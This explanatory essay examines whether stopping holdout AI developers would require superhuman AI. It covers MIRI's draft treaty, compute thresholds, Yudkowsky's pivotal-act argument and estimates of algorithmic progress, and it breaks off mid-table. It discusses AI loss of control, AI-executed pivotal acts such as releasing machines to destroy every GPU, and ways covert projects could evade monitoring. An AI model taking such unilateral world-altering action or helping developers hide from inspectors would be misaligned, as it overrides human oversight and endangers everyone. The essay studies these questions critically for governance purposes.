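# Whether stopping holdout AI developers requires superhuman capability

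## What are holdout developers, and what would stopping them mean?

A holdout developer is a state, firm, group or individual that keeps developing dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) after the main powers have agreed to stop or slow down. Any plan to limit advanced AI by treaty must account for holdouts, because a treaty restrains only those who sign it and comply with it. Some writers think governments could stop holdouts with the tools they already use against illicit weapons programmes. Others think only an AI far more capable than people could stop them. This second argument draws heavily on the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

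Both camps worry about what they call the acute risk period, when someone could build an AI that causes a global catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. They most fear superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Less capable AI could also do great harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon.

MIRI's *Summary* of a draft treaty, which its Technical Governance Team published in November 2025, opens with the claim that if "anyone, anywhere" builds a superhuman AI with present methods, catastrophe is the most likely outcome. The reasoning is roughly that nobody yet knows how to make sure such a system has the goals its makers intended. A system that outperforms people at hacking, persuasion and weapons design could pursue the wrong goals despite human resistance, far beyond the country where it started. The least careful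 developer therefore sets the level of risk for everyone. With a climate treaty, by contrast, the world gets most of the benefit if nine countries in ten cut their emissions.

Not everyone accepts this premise, and much of the dispute is about defence. A holdout that trails the leading developers would release its system into a world where others also have strong AI and might contain the damage. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, proposed improving the odds through "defensive acceleration", or heavy investment in technologies that favour the defender. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent regards the American technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). MIRI's team doubts that defence can keep up, noting in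 its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), that some technologies, including biological weapons, look much easier to use than to defend against.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, said in November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times, 2026). This supports the fear that a careless developer would lose control of a very capable system. Whether the rest of the world could then contain the system is a separate question, and nobody can safely test that in advance.

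### Compute, chips and thresholds

Developers train a modern AI model by having computers adjust billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs fit a vast body of examples. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Adding up a receipt with twenty items takes nineteen operations. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model to take more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a one followed by twenty-five zeros, and about thirty models had passed that mark by 2025, according to MIRI.

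This many operations requires specialised chips. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers. An H100-equivalent is any quantity of hardware that matches one H100 in performance. At full speed, an H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A home computer would need between one and three centuries to do 10²⁴ operations, while sixteen H100s would need two years and sixteen thousand would need less than a day. Real training runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data, but the ratios between these times stay the same.

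Governments can also control chips more easily than software, which is easy to copy and hide. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates them, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines needed to do so. Some proposals therefore set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which authorities would monitor, license or ban a run. MIRI's draft would require monitoring above 10²² FLOP and ban training above 10²⁴. For post-training, or further training of an existing model, the ban would begin at 10²³. Owners of more than sixteen H100-equivalents would have to move them into monitored facilities. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would suit a well-funded university lab.

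These limits are strict, with the ban on training starting at less than a tenth of the compute used for GPT-4. One reason to set it so low is algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods and data that reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. After a tenfold improvement, a run of 10²³ FLOP produces what once took 10²⁴, so an unchanged threshold of 10²⁴ would permit models it used to forbid. Better chips add to the problem by making each operation cheaper. To address this, MIRI's draft would let a treaty body revise the thresholds and would restrict research that could sharply cut the compute requirement. How long these measures can work depends on how fast that requirement falls.

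### Four kinds of holdout

A state outside the agreement has no need to hide. It makes its own laws, can spend billions and can direct its own scientists to the work. Chips are its weak point, since few countries can make good ones. Even China, the strongest rival to the United States, can legally buy no Nvidia chip better than the second-tier H200. In November 2026 Bessent, who was defending American chip policy, judged that China's own chip industry was "probably many years behind", AsiaOne reports. A smaller state would have to buy or smuggle its hardware. MIRI's draft does not require members to enforce the ban on outsiders, but they must help with, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against them.

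Other states might sign and cheat. A covert project is secret AI development by a party that has promised not to do it. It has a government's money and can recruit from a national pool of talent, but it can use only the chips that the government has not declared, and every engineer it hires is a possible leak. The key measure for inspectors is the response window, the time between the start of a violation and the point when it is too late to respond. MIRI's draft also lets states withdraw lawfully with twelve months' notice, during which the other members may make sure that the departing state keeps no capacity to build superintelligence. A government that badly wants such a system might well prefer cheating to leaving on those terms.

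A firm that evades its own government may begin with the world's best researchers and a very large stock of chips, and it can raise money on a scale few states could match. It is also easy for the government to reach, because its offices and bank accounts are within police jurisdiction, its data centres use conspicuous amounts of electricity, and its employees can report it.

People who use or modify open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, are individually the weakest holdouts and the hardest to count. A typical user has a small budget and a gaming computer or a few rented chips, and skill ranges from a hobbyist's to a professional's. But these users start from a finished model that someone else has already paid for. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander note in a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent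 AI risks* (2026), that users can alter such models without the developer's knowledge or control, which makes it hard to keep the original safeguards in place. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, once AI systems can help with AI research, their spread increases the number of people able to work at the frontier. Open-weight models could therefore strengthen every other kind of holdout, which is why the policy on releasing them matters to a treaty.

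### Stopping them for good, or for long enough

"Stopping" holdouts can mean that nobody ever builds the dangerous system, or that nobody builds it until safe methods exist. MIRI's draft agreement aims for delay, which MIRI says would provide "breathing room" to strengthen international coordination, make critical infrastructure more resilient and work out how to design superhuman minds safely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* favours a halt until the field has justified confidence that it can proceed without catastrophic risk, and says this might take decades of research.

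A made-up example shows how much the length of time matters. Suppose ten holdouts each have an independent 1 percent chance of success per year. The chance that at least one succeeds within *t* years is 1 − 0.99^(10*t*), which is about 40 percent over five years and 87 percent over twenty, and approaches certainty if there is no end date. Cutting each holdout's yearly chance to 0.1 percent lowers the twenty-year figure to about 18 percent, which might be worth having if safe methods arrive by then. It would still fail as a permanent arrangement, because the yearly chance would have to keep shrinking towards zero while algorithmic progress pushes it up.

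Delay requires less of the enforcers, but a developer who ignores safety today may go on ignoring it after safe methods exist. The agenda lists "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a halt. The acute risk period can end only if safe methods also change the holdout's situation. Safe AI might become so cheap and useful that hardly anyone has a reason to build the unsafe kind, or trustworthy AI might become strong enough to guard against whatever the remaining holdouts produce. Superhuman enforcement could therefore be needed at the end of a delay, but by then people would have grounds to trust the system doing the enforcing.

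Permanent prevention is itself risky, because anyone who can stop every developer everywhere, forever, can probably stop much else too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* counts a stable global authoritarian regime among the catastrophes to avoid.

### Three levels of means

The lowest level is human institutions using present tools. They typically rely on legible enforcement, meaning measures that officials and the public can follow and check, such as chip registers, inspections and sanctions. Military strikes are the most extreme measure at this level. All the measures in MIRI's draft are at this level. It provides for trade restrictions, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council, and if those fail, it allows targeted cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence.

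The next case is AI labour in bulk, at roughly human level. A hundred thousand AI analysts, for example, could work around the clock comparing customs records with electricity use, studying satellite images and reading the code of every monitored training run. A person could do or check any one of these tasks, given enough time, but the AI adds volume and speed. Holdouts can use the same kind of labour for research and concealment, so the outcome depends on which side has more of it and whose job is easier.

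AI beyond human ability ranges from a system that surpasses people in one field, such as finding flaws in software, to full superintelligence. Overwhelming capability, at the far end of this range, is power so far beyond that of every rival that their resistance does not affect the outcome. A developer who had it might carry out a pivotal act, a single large action that ends the acute risk period, for example by disabling every other dangerous project. One route to such power is a crash programme in which the US government tries to turn a lead in AI into a decisive advantage over everyone else. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates this route as carrying a high risk of loss of control, war and lock-in of a bad regime. MIRI's team prefers a halt, so its low rating of the alternative is to be expected, but the difficulty is real, because people who tried to end the danger this way would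 first have to build the kind of system they fear, before anyone knows how to make it safe.

To say that enforcement "needs AI" is thus a modest claim if it means tireless analysts and a drastic one if it means superintelligence.

### Where things stood in December 2026

No binding international agreement limits how powerful an AI anyone may train. Strictly speaking, there are no holdouts yet, because the main powers have not agreed to stop or slow down. The strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind. Neither the Chinese nor the American government wants to restrict open models. MacCarthy and Schonander report that almost all of China's models are open, and that the United States does not restrict such models and officially encourages them.

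At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, and the Chinese text refers to an AI dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as saying its purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits". According to Bessent, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xi also called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Neither side has explained how the military understanding will work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump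 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The understanding concerns the use of AI in war and does not limit what anyone may build.

MacCarthy and Schonander think the talks should stay about this modest. They want technical experts to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, and they advise both governments against seeking a binding treaty or even shared norms. MIRI hopes for a treaty, but the 2026 talks would fit its plan too, because that plan starts with limited information sharing and secure channels between officials and reaches verified limits on training only later.

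Wider agreement looks no closer. The United States, which holds the G20 presidency in 2026, has pressed the other large economies in the group not to create new bodies to oversee AI, as Stan reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). Britain takes over in 2027 and wants the opposite approach. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, based on the principle that humans must always keep control. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: AI does what people want, and they can step in when it goes wrong; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The announcement proposes no limit on training compute and no penalty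 for countries that don't join.

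## Why do some argue that only overwhelming capability would be enough?

Yudkowsky gave this argument its best-known form in *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect catastrophe that he published in June 2022. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. Most of the list concerns alignment, the problem of giving a powerful AI the goals its makers intend. In items 4 to 7, Yudkowsky explains why he thinks nobody can escape that problem by agreeing not to build dangerous AI, or by building only weak AI. The items are brief and polemical and leave some steps unstated. Set out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

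1. One holdout is enough. If anybody builds a sufficiently powerful unaligned AI, everyone dies, however careful the rest of the world has been.
2. Ever weaker actors become able to build it. Chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others can too.
3. Joint restraint only postpones this. If all the powerful developers abstain, a less powerful one gets there later.
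4. The other developers do not want to be stopped, and they are about as strong as whoever is trying to stop them.
5. Stopping them therefore takes an AI that can do things its makers could not do, or even work out how to do.
6. No AI of that kind is safe merely because it is weak. Its makers must have solved alignment, at least for the task in hand.

If all this is right, the first developer with powerful AI must soon use it for a pivotal act, because the next developer is only months or a few years behind. Yudkowsky's running example is Facebook's AI laboratory, whose leaders he accused of disdaining all talk of safety. He argues that a careful laboratory gains nothing by building a harmless AI if Facebook destroys the world six months later.

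### Earlier versions

Parts of this view appear in Yudkowsky (2008), a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* that sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs one well-funded group, a majoritarian strategy needs most people, and a unanimous strategy needs everybody. Yudkowsky thought that giving up a dangerous technology usually requires unanimity, which he considered impossible. A majority would be enough only if a lone defector could not cause a global catastrophe, and he suspected that with AI one could. He therefore concentrated on a local strategy of making sure the first very capable AI was friendly.

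The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a possible end state in which a single decision-making agency sits at the top of the world order and is strong enough to prevent threats to its own position. That agency could be an AI, a world government or a dictatorship, so the definition doesn't specify where its strength comes from.

The term "pivotal act" is narrower. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work that Yudkowsky helped to found, defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The entry compares AI research to dealing cards until either an ace, representing a good or disastrous superintelligence, turns up or some other card stops the deal. Slowing the deal by 1 percent does not count as pivotal, nor does raising the chance of a good superintelligence from 50 to 51 percent. Actions that do count include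 preventing all hostile superintelligences, making people much more intelligent, and copying human researchers into computers that run them at high speed. Arbital classes a world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies as only a borderline case, even though it is the item on its lists most like a strict treaty.

### Does restraint only delay the danger?

Some argue that AI differs from most things governments control because a single holdout could be enough to cause a catastrophe. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published alongside the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares AI with nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states low, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired the bomb. Four failures in half a century seem a fair record for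 nuclear weapons, but the same record would be a disaster for AI if, as the annotations maintain, a single superintelligence is as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

How far the premise holds depends partly on how fast AI improves once it reaches roughly human ability. If it goes far beyond that level within weeks, whoever gets there first may overpower everyone else, whereas if this takes years, others have time to notice and respond. MIRI's essay *The Problem* argues against building superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely, and one critic objected that its case relies on very fast improvement. However, a halt helps a holdout in one way, because the countries that comply will have held back their own AI, so a violator who succeeds will face weaker defences than in an open race.

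The premise that ever weaker actors could build dangerous AI is easier to quantify. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the full version of the MIRI draft described above, uses an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If the first dangerous system cost $1 billion to train, the same result would cost about $110 million two years later, $12 million after four years and $1.4 million after six, even if chips got no cheaper. The $1 billion is an invented figure, and nobody knows the real one. But any steady decline would eventually bring the cost within reach of small states, then firms, then individuals, unless there is a minimum amount of computation that every algorithm needs.

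Yudkowsky allows one exception to the claim that restraint only postpones the time limit. In item 4, he writes that the limit would disappear if progress in both hardware and software stopped completely across the whole Earth. In 2022 he plainly did not expect this. His argument that only AI could stop the holdouts therefore rested on his judgement that people would not impose such a halt.

The word "complete" is also stronger than necessary. At a threefold yearly improvement, the cost of a dangerous system falls a thousandfold in a little over six years. If restrictions on research cut the improvement to 1.3-fold a year, the same fall takes about 26 years. An arrangement needs to stop progress entirely only if it is meant to last forever, whereas one meant to last until alignment researchers succeed only needs to slow progress enough to give them time. Whether governments could slow research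 that much is a separate question.

### As strong as whom?

The argument assumes that the other developers are about as strong as whoever opposes them. This is its weakest premise when applied to treaties, but it fits a laboratory well. In 2022, a company worried about its competitors had no right to inspect their computers and no way to shut them down. If they refused its request to stop, its only other option was perhaps to build something that would give it power over them.

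Governments, however, already have overwhelming capability over some holdouts, and it comes from ordinary economic and military strength. A state that wants to close a company on its own territory has courts and police, and the company has neither. The United States and China together could cut a small country off from chips, money and trade, or destroy a data centre there. So someone can accept that only overwhelming capability would be enough without concluding that it has to come from AI.

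Scher and colleagues' estimates in the MIRI proposal depend heavily on which countries act. They think that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China, without enforcement on third parties, would probably last a couple of years, until the next closest developer caught up. But they believe a coalition led by both countries, and seriously worried about superintelligence, could bring in the remaining developers or suppress them. They base this last claim on the two countries' influence and lead in AI, and do not work through a confrontation with any particular state. Their judgement is reasonable for most countries but much less certain for a nuclear power.

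In a TIME article in March 2023, nine months after *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with a ceiling on computing power that would fall as algorithms improve. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, the members should be willing to destroy it by airstrike. In notes he added within days, he imagined the United States, Britain and China facing a Russia that refuses to join and threatens nuclear retaliation. He argued that the allies should announce well in advance that they would strike anyway. He did not propose using nuclear weapons first. The precedent he gave was Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor at Osirak.

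He says in the same notes that a plan that needed every country to sign voluntarily would be impossible, whereas a coalition willing to use force would be merely "extraordinary". If strong countries can coerce weak ones, only the strong ones have to agree. This is a real change from the 2008 scheme, in which halting a technology tended to require unanimity.

The premise of equal strength still holds in some cases. The United States and China cannot force each other to stop without unacceptable losses, so the coalition has to begin with consent. A small state that built superintelligence would no longer be weak, so the coalition has to use its advantage before the project is finished. Strength is also useless against people the coalition cannot find. As the computing requirement falls, more of the possible holdouts will be groups that any police force could easily arrest if it knew where they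 were. The difficulty with these groups is detection, and the argument about matching an opponent's power has little bearing on that.

### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky uses "burn all GPUs" as a measure of how powerful a laboratory's AI would have to be if the laboratory had no coalition behind it. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips on which developers train most AI models. He imagines an AI that designs microscopic machines and releases them into the open air to find and destroy these chips everywhere in the world.

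He does not recommend shutting down every GPU on Earth. He calls this example a mild overestimate of the power needed to keep somebody else from destroying the world within six months to three years. He says all the pivotal acts he knows of are far outside what people will discuss politely, so he uses one he can honestly disown. He tests alignment research proposals by asking whether they could align a system capable of this act. In his view, many clever-sounding proposals fail at once because they apply only to systems too weak to carry it out.

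The example also shows why Yudkowsky regards the job as dangerous. The machines would have to operate among living things and vital equipment without damaging them, in conditions nobody could rehearse. An AI that can design these machines can presumably also design weapons. Destroying the chips once would not be enough, because factories could make more, and manufacturers might disguise new chips or adapt ordinary processors to the work. Although he describes this as a single act, the AI would have to keep watch and respond for as long as the danger lasted, which looks a lot like permanent enforcement.

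### The dispute over weak pivotal acts

Yudkowsky says there is no "pivotal weak act", meaning a use of AI modest enough to be safe without alignment yet strong enough to stop every other dangerous project. He says people have looked for one and found nothing, and he sees no reason why one should exist. The reasoning is roughly that if people could carry out such an act by themselves, they would not need to wait for AI. If they do need AI, it must be finding plans that its makers could not, and they will be poorly placed to check what those plans would do.

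The first half of the dilemma confuses what people can do with what they are willing to do. Governments know how to close data centres and bomb chip factories. They have not done so because they do not want to, so the continuing danger is not evidence that they cannot end it. This does not refute Yudkowsky's claim about weak pivotal acts, since he defines them as acts that require AI. But it does undermine his use of that claim to show that somebody must build a very powerful system.

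The argument also does not account for large amounts of AI labour. People could check such work piece by piece, yet it might still change the outcome if enforcement was failing for lack of inspectors.

People can also check some superhuman results. A mathematical proof can be very hard to find but quite easy for a simple program to verify. In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and nobody had to trust the AI's motives to accept it. Arbital gives proving the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an achievement that is not pivotal, and the proof indeed did nothing to restrain any developer. Yudkowsky also claims, in a later item, that no pivotal plan can be checked this easily, because its effects pass through a world too complicated for people to trace. That argument is persuasive for machines released into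 the open air, but much less so for a list of suspicious warehouses, which inspectors can visit.

Another objection, made by Andrew Critch in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), is that many people and institutions could together bring about the change that Yudkowsky expects from a single act. For example, if twenty independent measures each remove a tenth of the remaining risk, about 12 percent of the original risk is left, although no single measure would count as pivotal. But real measures are seldom independent. Twenty rules that all depend on knowing where the chips are will fail together against someone who has hidden them, and a long list of mildly helpful policies may never end the acute risk period.

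Yudkowsky's claim is plausible for a lone laboratory that wants to end the danger with a single action. He has not shown that it holds for governments that can add AI to the powers they already have. A fairly small group of people failed to find a way to stop holdouts with less capability, which is weak evidence that no such way exists.

### From the pivotal act to the treaty

MIRI once planned around a pivotal act. In a strategy statement for its donors, MIRI (2017) expected that ending the acute risk period would require new technology, and that the most likely way to get it in time was a "minimal aligned AGI". This system would have only the abilities needed for a small set of science and engineering tasks, since each extra ability would make it harder to align. The project that built it would need trustworthy leadership, tight security and a long enough lead over its rivals to spend time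 on safety. MIRI knew of no project that met all its conditions.

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI changed its priorities in 2023 and explained why in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. Until recently, it had thought an international ban so difficult to enforce that it placed much more hope in using aligned AI to address proliferation. Then its confidence in a timely technical solution fell further, while policymakers and the public responded better than expected to warnings about extinction, particularly after the release of ChatGPT. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* describes the hope for intergovernmental agreement as having risen "relatively speaking". The strategy update still calls such policy efforts very unlikely to succeed, and recommends them because every other plan looks worse.

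In November 2025, Scher and colleagues made a proposal that they believe would be technically sufficient to forestall superintelligence "if implemented today". They add that the political will for it does not yet exist.

The proposal is mostly consistent with the statement in *AGI Ruin* that the world cannot just decide not to build AGI. It tries to bring about the exception in item 4 by restricting both chips and research, and it replaces unanimous consent with a coalition that can put pressure on outsiders. Yudkowsky did not co-write it, but his 2023 article has the same structure. He also wrote at the time that he did not expect governments to adopt his policy and that he expected everyone to die. One can consistently believe that a halt would work and that it will not happen. The main change between 2022 and 2025 was in the obstacle MIRI thought worth attacking, which shifted from the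 lack of a safe and powerful AI to the lack of political will.

Item 4 requires a complete stop, but the proposal leaves existing chips in use and tries to keep the limits on research narrow. Scher and colleagues can call this sufficient because they aim only for delay. They concede that it is hard to predict how well the verification and enforcement would work, and that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. That the scheme is "technically sufficient" is therefore its designers' considered opinion, and no government has tried anything like it.

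MIRI also still sees a need for greater-than-human ability. According to a note in the strategy update, Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence, and would rather enhance human minds first and let the resulting people solve the problem. Arbital's list of potential pivotal acts includes much more intelligent humans. Under this plan, ordinary governments would contain the danger for some decades until something superhuman, not necessarily an AI, ended it.

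Political will would also matter under the older plan. A company that used its AI to disable every rival's chips would be attacking other people's property, and its home government would have strong reasons to seize the system. A company probably could not carry out a pivotal act without either the support of a major state or enough power to ignore every state.

If governments won't yet agree to a halt, MIRI's second choice is an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous projects later if policymakers decide to. But the judgement that a halt would be enough applied to the technology of late 2025. At a threefold improvement each year, inspectors have to monitor clusters a third as large every year to get the same assurance. Scher and colleagues warn that if the trend continues, ordinary consumer computers will eventually be dangerous.

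## How fast does the compute needed for a dangerous system fall?

A short formula gives the date when small computers become dangerous. Suppose training a capability takes *C* operations today, and efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years, training the same capability requires *C* / *r*ᵗ operations. A holdout who can perform *B* operations can train it once *C* / *r*ᵗ has fallen to *B*, which takes log(*C*/*B*) / log(*r*) years.

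Under MIRI's draft agreement, anyone could own up to sixteen H100s outside a monitored facility. Each chip does about 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed, and a competent team might use 40 percent of that capacity. Over a year of about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, the sixteen chips would do 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷, or about 2 × 10²³ operations. Suppose a dangerous system would need 10²⁶ operations today, an invented figure that is less than ten times what GPT-4 took. That requirement would have to fall about 500-fold, which takes 5.7 years if *r* is 3 and 2.7 years if *r* is 10. The training run then takes another year.

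An error in *r* changes the holdout's wait much more than an error in *C*. If *C* were actually 10²⁷, the wait would be 2.1 years longer at the slower rate and one year longer at the faster rate. If *r* were 1.5, the wait would be 15 years, and if *r* were 50, it would be about 19 months.

The formula counts operations, but a holdout with a fixed budget also gains from cheaper chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites evidence that the computing power of AI chips per dollar doubles about every two years. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, this divides the cost of a given capability by about 4.2 each year. A cap expressed in H100-equivalents partly offsets the effect, because cheaper chips let more people reach the cap but don't let anyone exceed it.

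### Estimating the yearly factor

Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, is the lead author of two of the main studies and reviewed the field in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Ho calls the simplest method "lines on a graph". Researchers pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and plot compute against release date. The slope of the line gives *r*. Other researchers fit an equation relating performance to compute and time across many models, and calculate *r* from the fitted values.

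The standard historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted an equation to models from 2012 to 2023. The equation builds on a scaling law, a formula that predicts a language model's error from its number of parameters and the amount of text it learned from. It multiplies both quantities by factors that grow each year, so a newer model counts as having more parameters and text than it really has. The fit implies that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, usually rounded to 3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 64. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for a 7.2-fold gain by itself, which Epoch AI's summary of the study equates with almost two years of progress.

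That estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text. It also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one time, which Ho now calls clearly false.

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, become too easy within a year or two. For a newer estimate, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. It assumed that capability equals *k* log(*F*) + *b*, where *F* is training compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. It estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained several sizes in each generation with the same recipe. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor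 of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The value of *k* is based on only twelve Llama models from three generations. Taken separately, the generations give yearly factors of 5, 4 and 20, with confidence intervals that together run from 1 to 50. At a factor of 1, the compute requirement would not fall, and the sixteen H100s would never be enough for a dangerous system.

In the 2026 review, Ho's best guess was that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. Unlike the older figure, this one includes post-training. Ho also describes a reason tenfold looks high as a long-run average. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model's methods would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs look rather alike.

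### Catching up with a leader

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, who led the writing of MIRI's draft agreement, argues that people often confuse two rates. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods would bring to the best AI if compute stayed fixed. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to repeat an existing achievement falls. Developers who are catching up know that the goal is possible, often know roughly how the leader reached it, and can train their models on the leader's outputs.

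Scher drew lines on a graph for models released between March 2023 and September 2025, using an index that averages ten benchmarks. The weighted mean of the slopes implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 57 a year, and the median implies a factor of 16. After considering other evidence, Scher settled on 20, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 200. As a rough check, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a factor of about 40 a year.

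The method is fragile. It gives a factor of 30,000 a year at one capability level and 2 at another. Because the line always passes through the model that used the least compute, underestimating a model's compute makes progress look faster. Newer models may also do well partly because their developers tuned them to the benchmarks. A critic who raised several of these objections still forecast a fall of about thirteenfold over the next year in one of Scher's cases, so the dispute is mostly about how far the rate exceeds a factor of 3 a year.

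DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher predicted that a year later 1.9 × 10²³ operations would be enough to match it, which is almost exactly what sixteen H100s can do in a year.

The rate that applies to a holdout depends on whether anyone has already built the dangerous system. If the leading developers stop before that point, the holdout must make the last advances with nobody to copy, so the frontier rate is the better guide. If the leaders build the system first and then agree to stop, the holdout is catching up with a known target, and stolen or published outputs would speed its work. Reaching an agreement a year earlier could therefore delay the holdout by more than a year.

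### Better data, and gains that need scale

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. Beren Millidge (2025) argued this from experience in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, and Patel and Han (2026) tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of text, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. Over the period, better data cut the compute requirement 12-fold and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it by a factor of only 1.57 per year.

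The overall rate is slow, which helps enforcement, but the improved collections are public, so a holdout can download years of other people's work without understanding how they did it. Most of the collections are selected from the same stock of web pages, so filtering can't keep producing improvements forever. Patel and Han, whose largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, warn that careful filtering may matter less for big models.

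The gain from better algorithms also depends on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023. They retrained small models with individual improvements removed and found that most improvements gave less than a twofold gain. The improvements also overlapped, so their measured combined gain was 7.9-fold, rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous allowances for things they did not test, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

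They think the rest of the gain depends on the size of the training run. When they compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network, the transformer's advantage grew with compute. In a review, Ho estimates from their results that the advantage was about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to the large training runs of 2023, at about 1.3 × 10²² operations, gives a total gain from all sources of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Most of that gain comes from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

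If this is right, small developers have gained far less from a decade of research than large ones. At 10¹⁶ operations, methods may have improved only 20-fold, less than hardware did. But the sixteen H100s would perform 2 × 10²³ operations in a year, which is above the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of thousands of times. Their owners would therefore benefit from nearly all the progress made so far and would miss only future improvements that need still larger runs.

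The extrapolation also goes far beyond the experiments, none of which used more than about 10¹⁸ operations. Those with LSTMs used fewer than 10¹⁷. Ho adds that capabilities improved over the year to early 2026 with little growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if progress comes mainly from scale.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, also estimates slow progress, but uses a different method. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer itself, have produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018. As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small program that reproduces GPT-2's performance for $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original seven years earlier. Byrnes attributes a factor of 6 of this 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware, which leaves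 a factor of 100 over seven years, or about 1.9 per year. A reply titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* cites published models that needed less than a tenth of the compute on one benchmark without copying from a larger model. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates progress at a factor of about 1.6 per year when data and model size stay fixed.

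### Carrying the trend into a halt

The table below applies several of these estimates to the same example, a 10²⁶-operation system and a holdout with sixteen H100s.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor | Years until the chips suffice |
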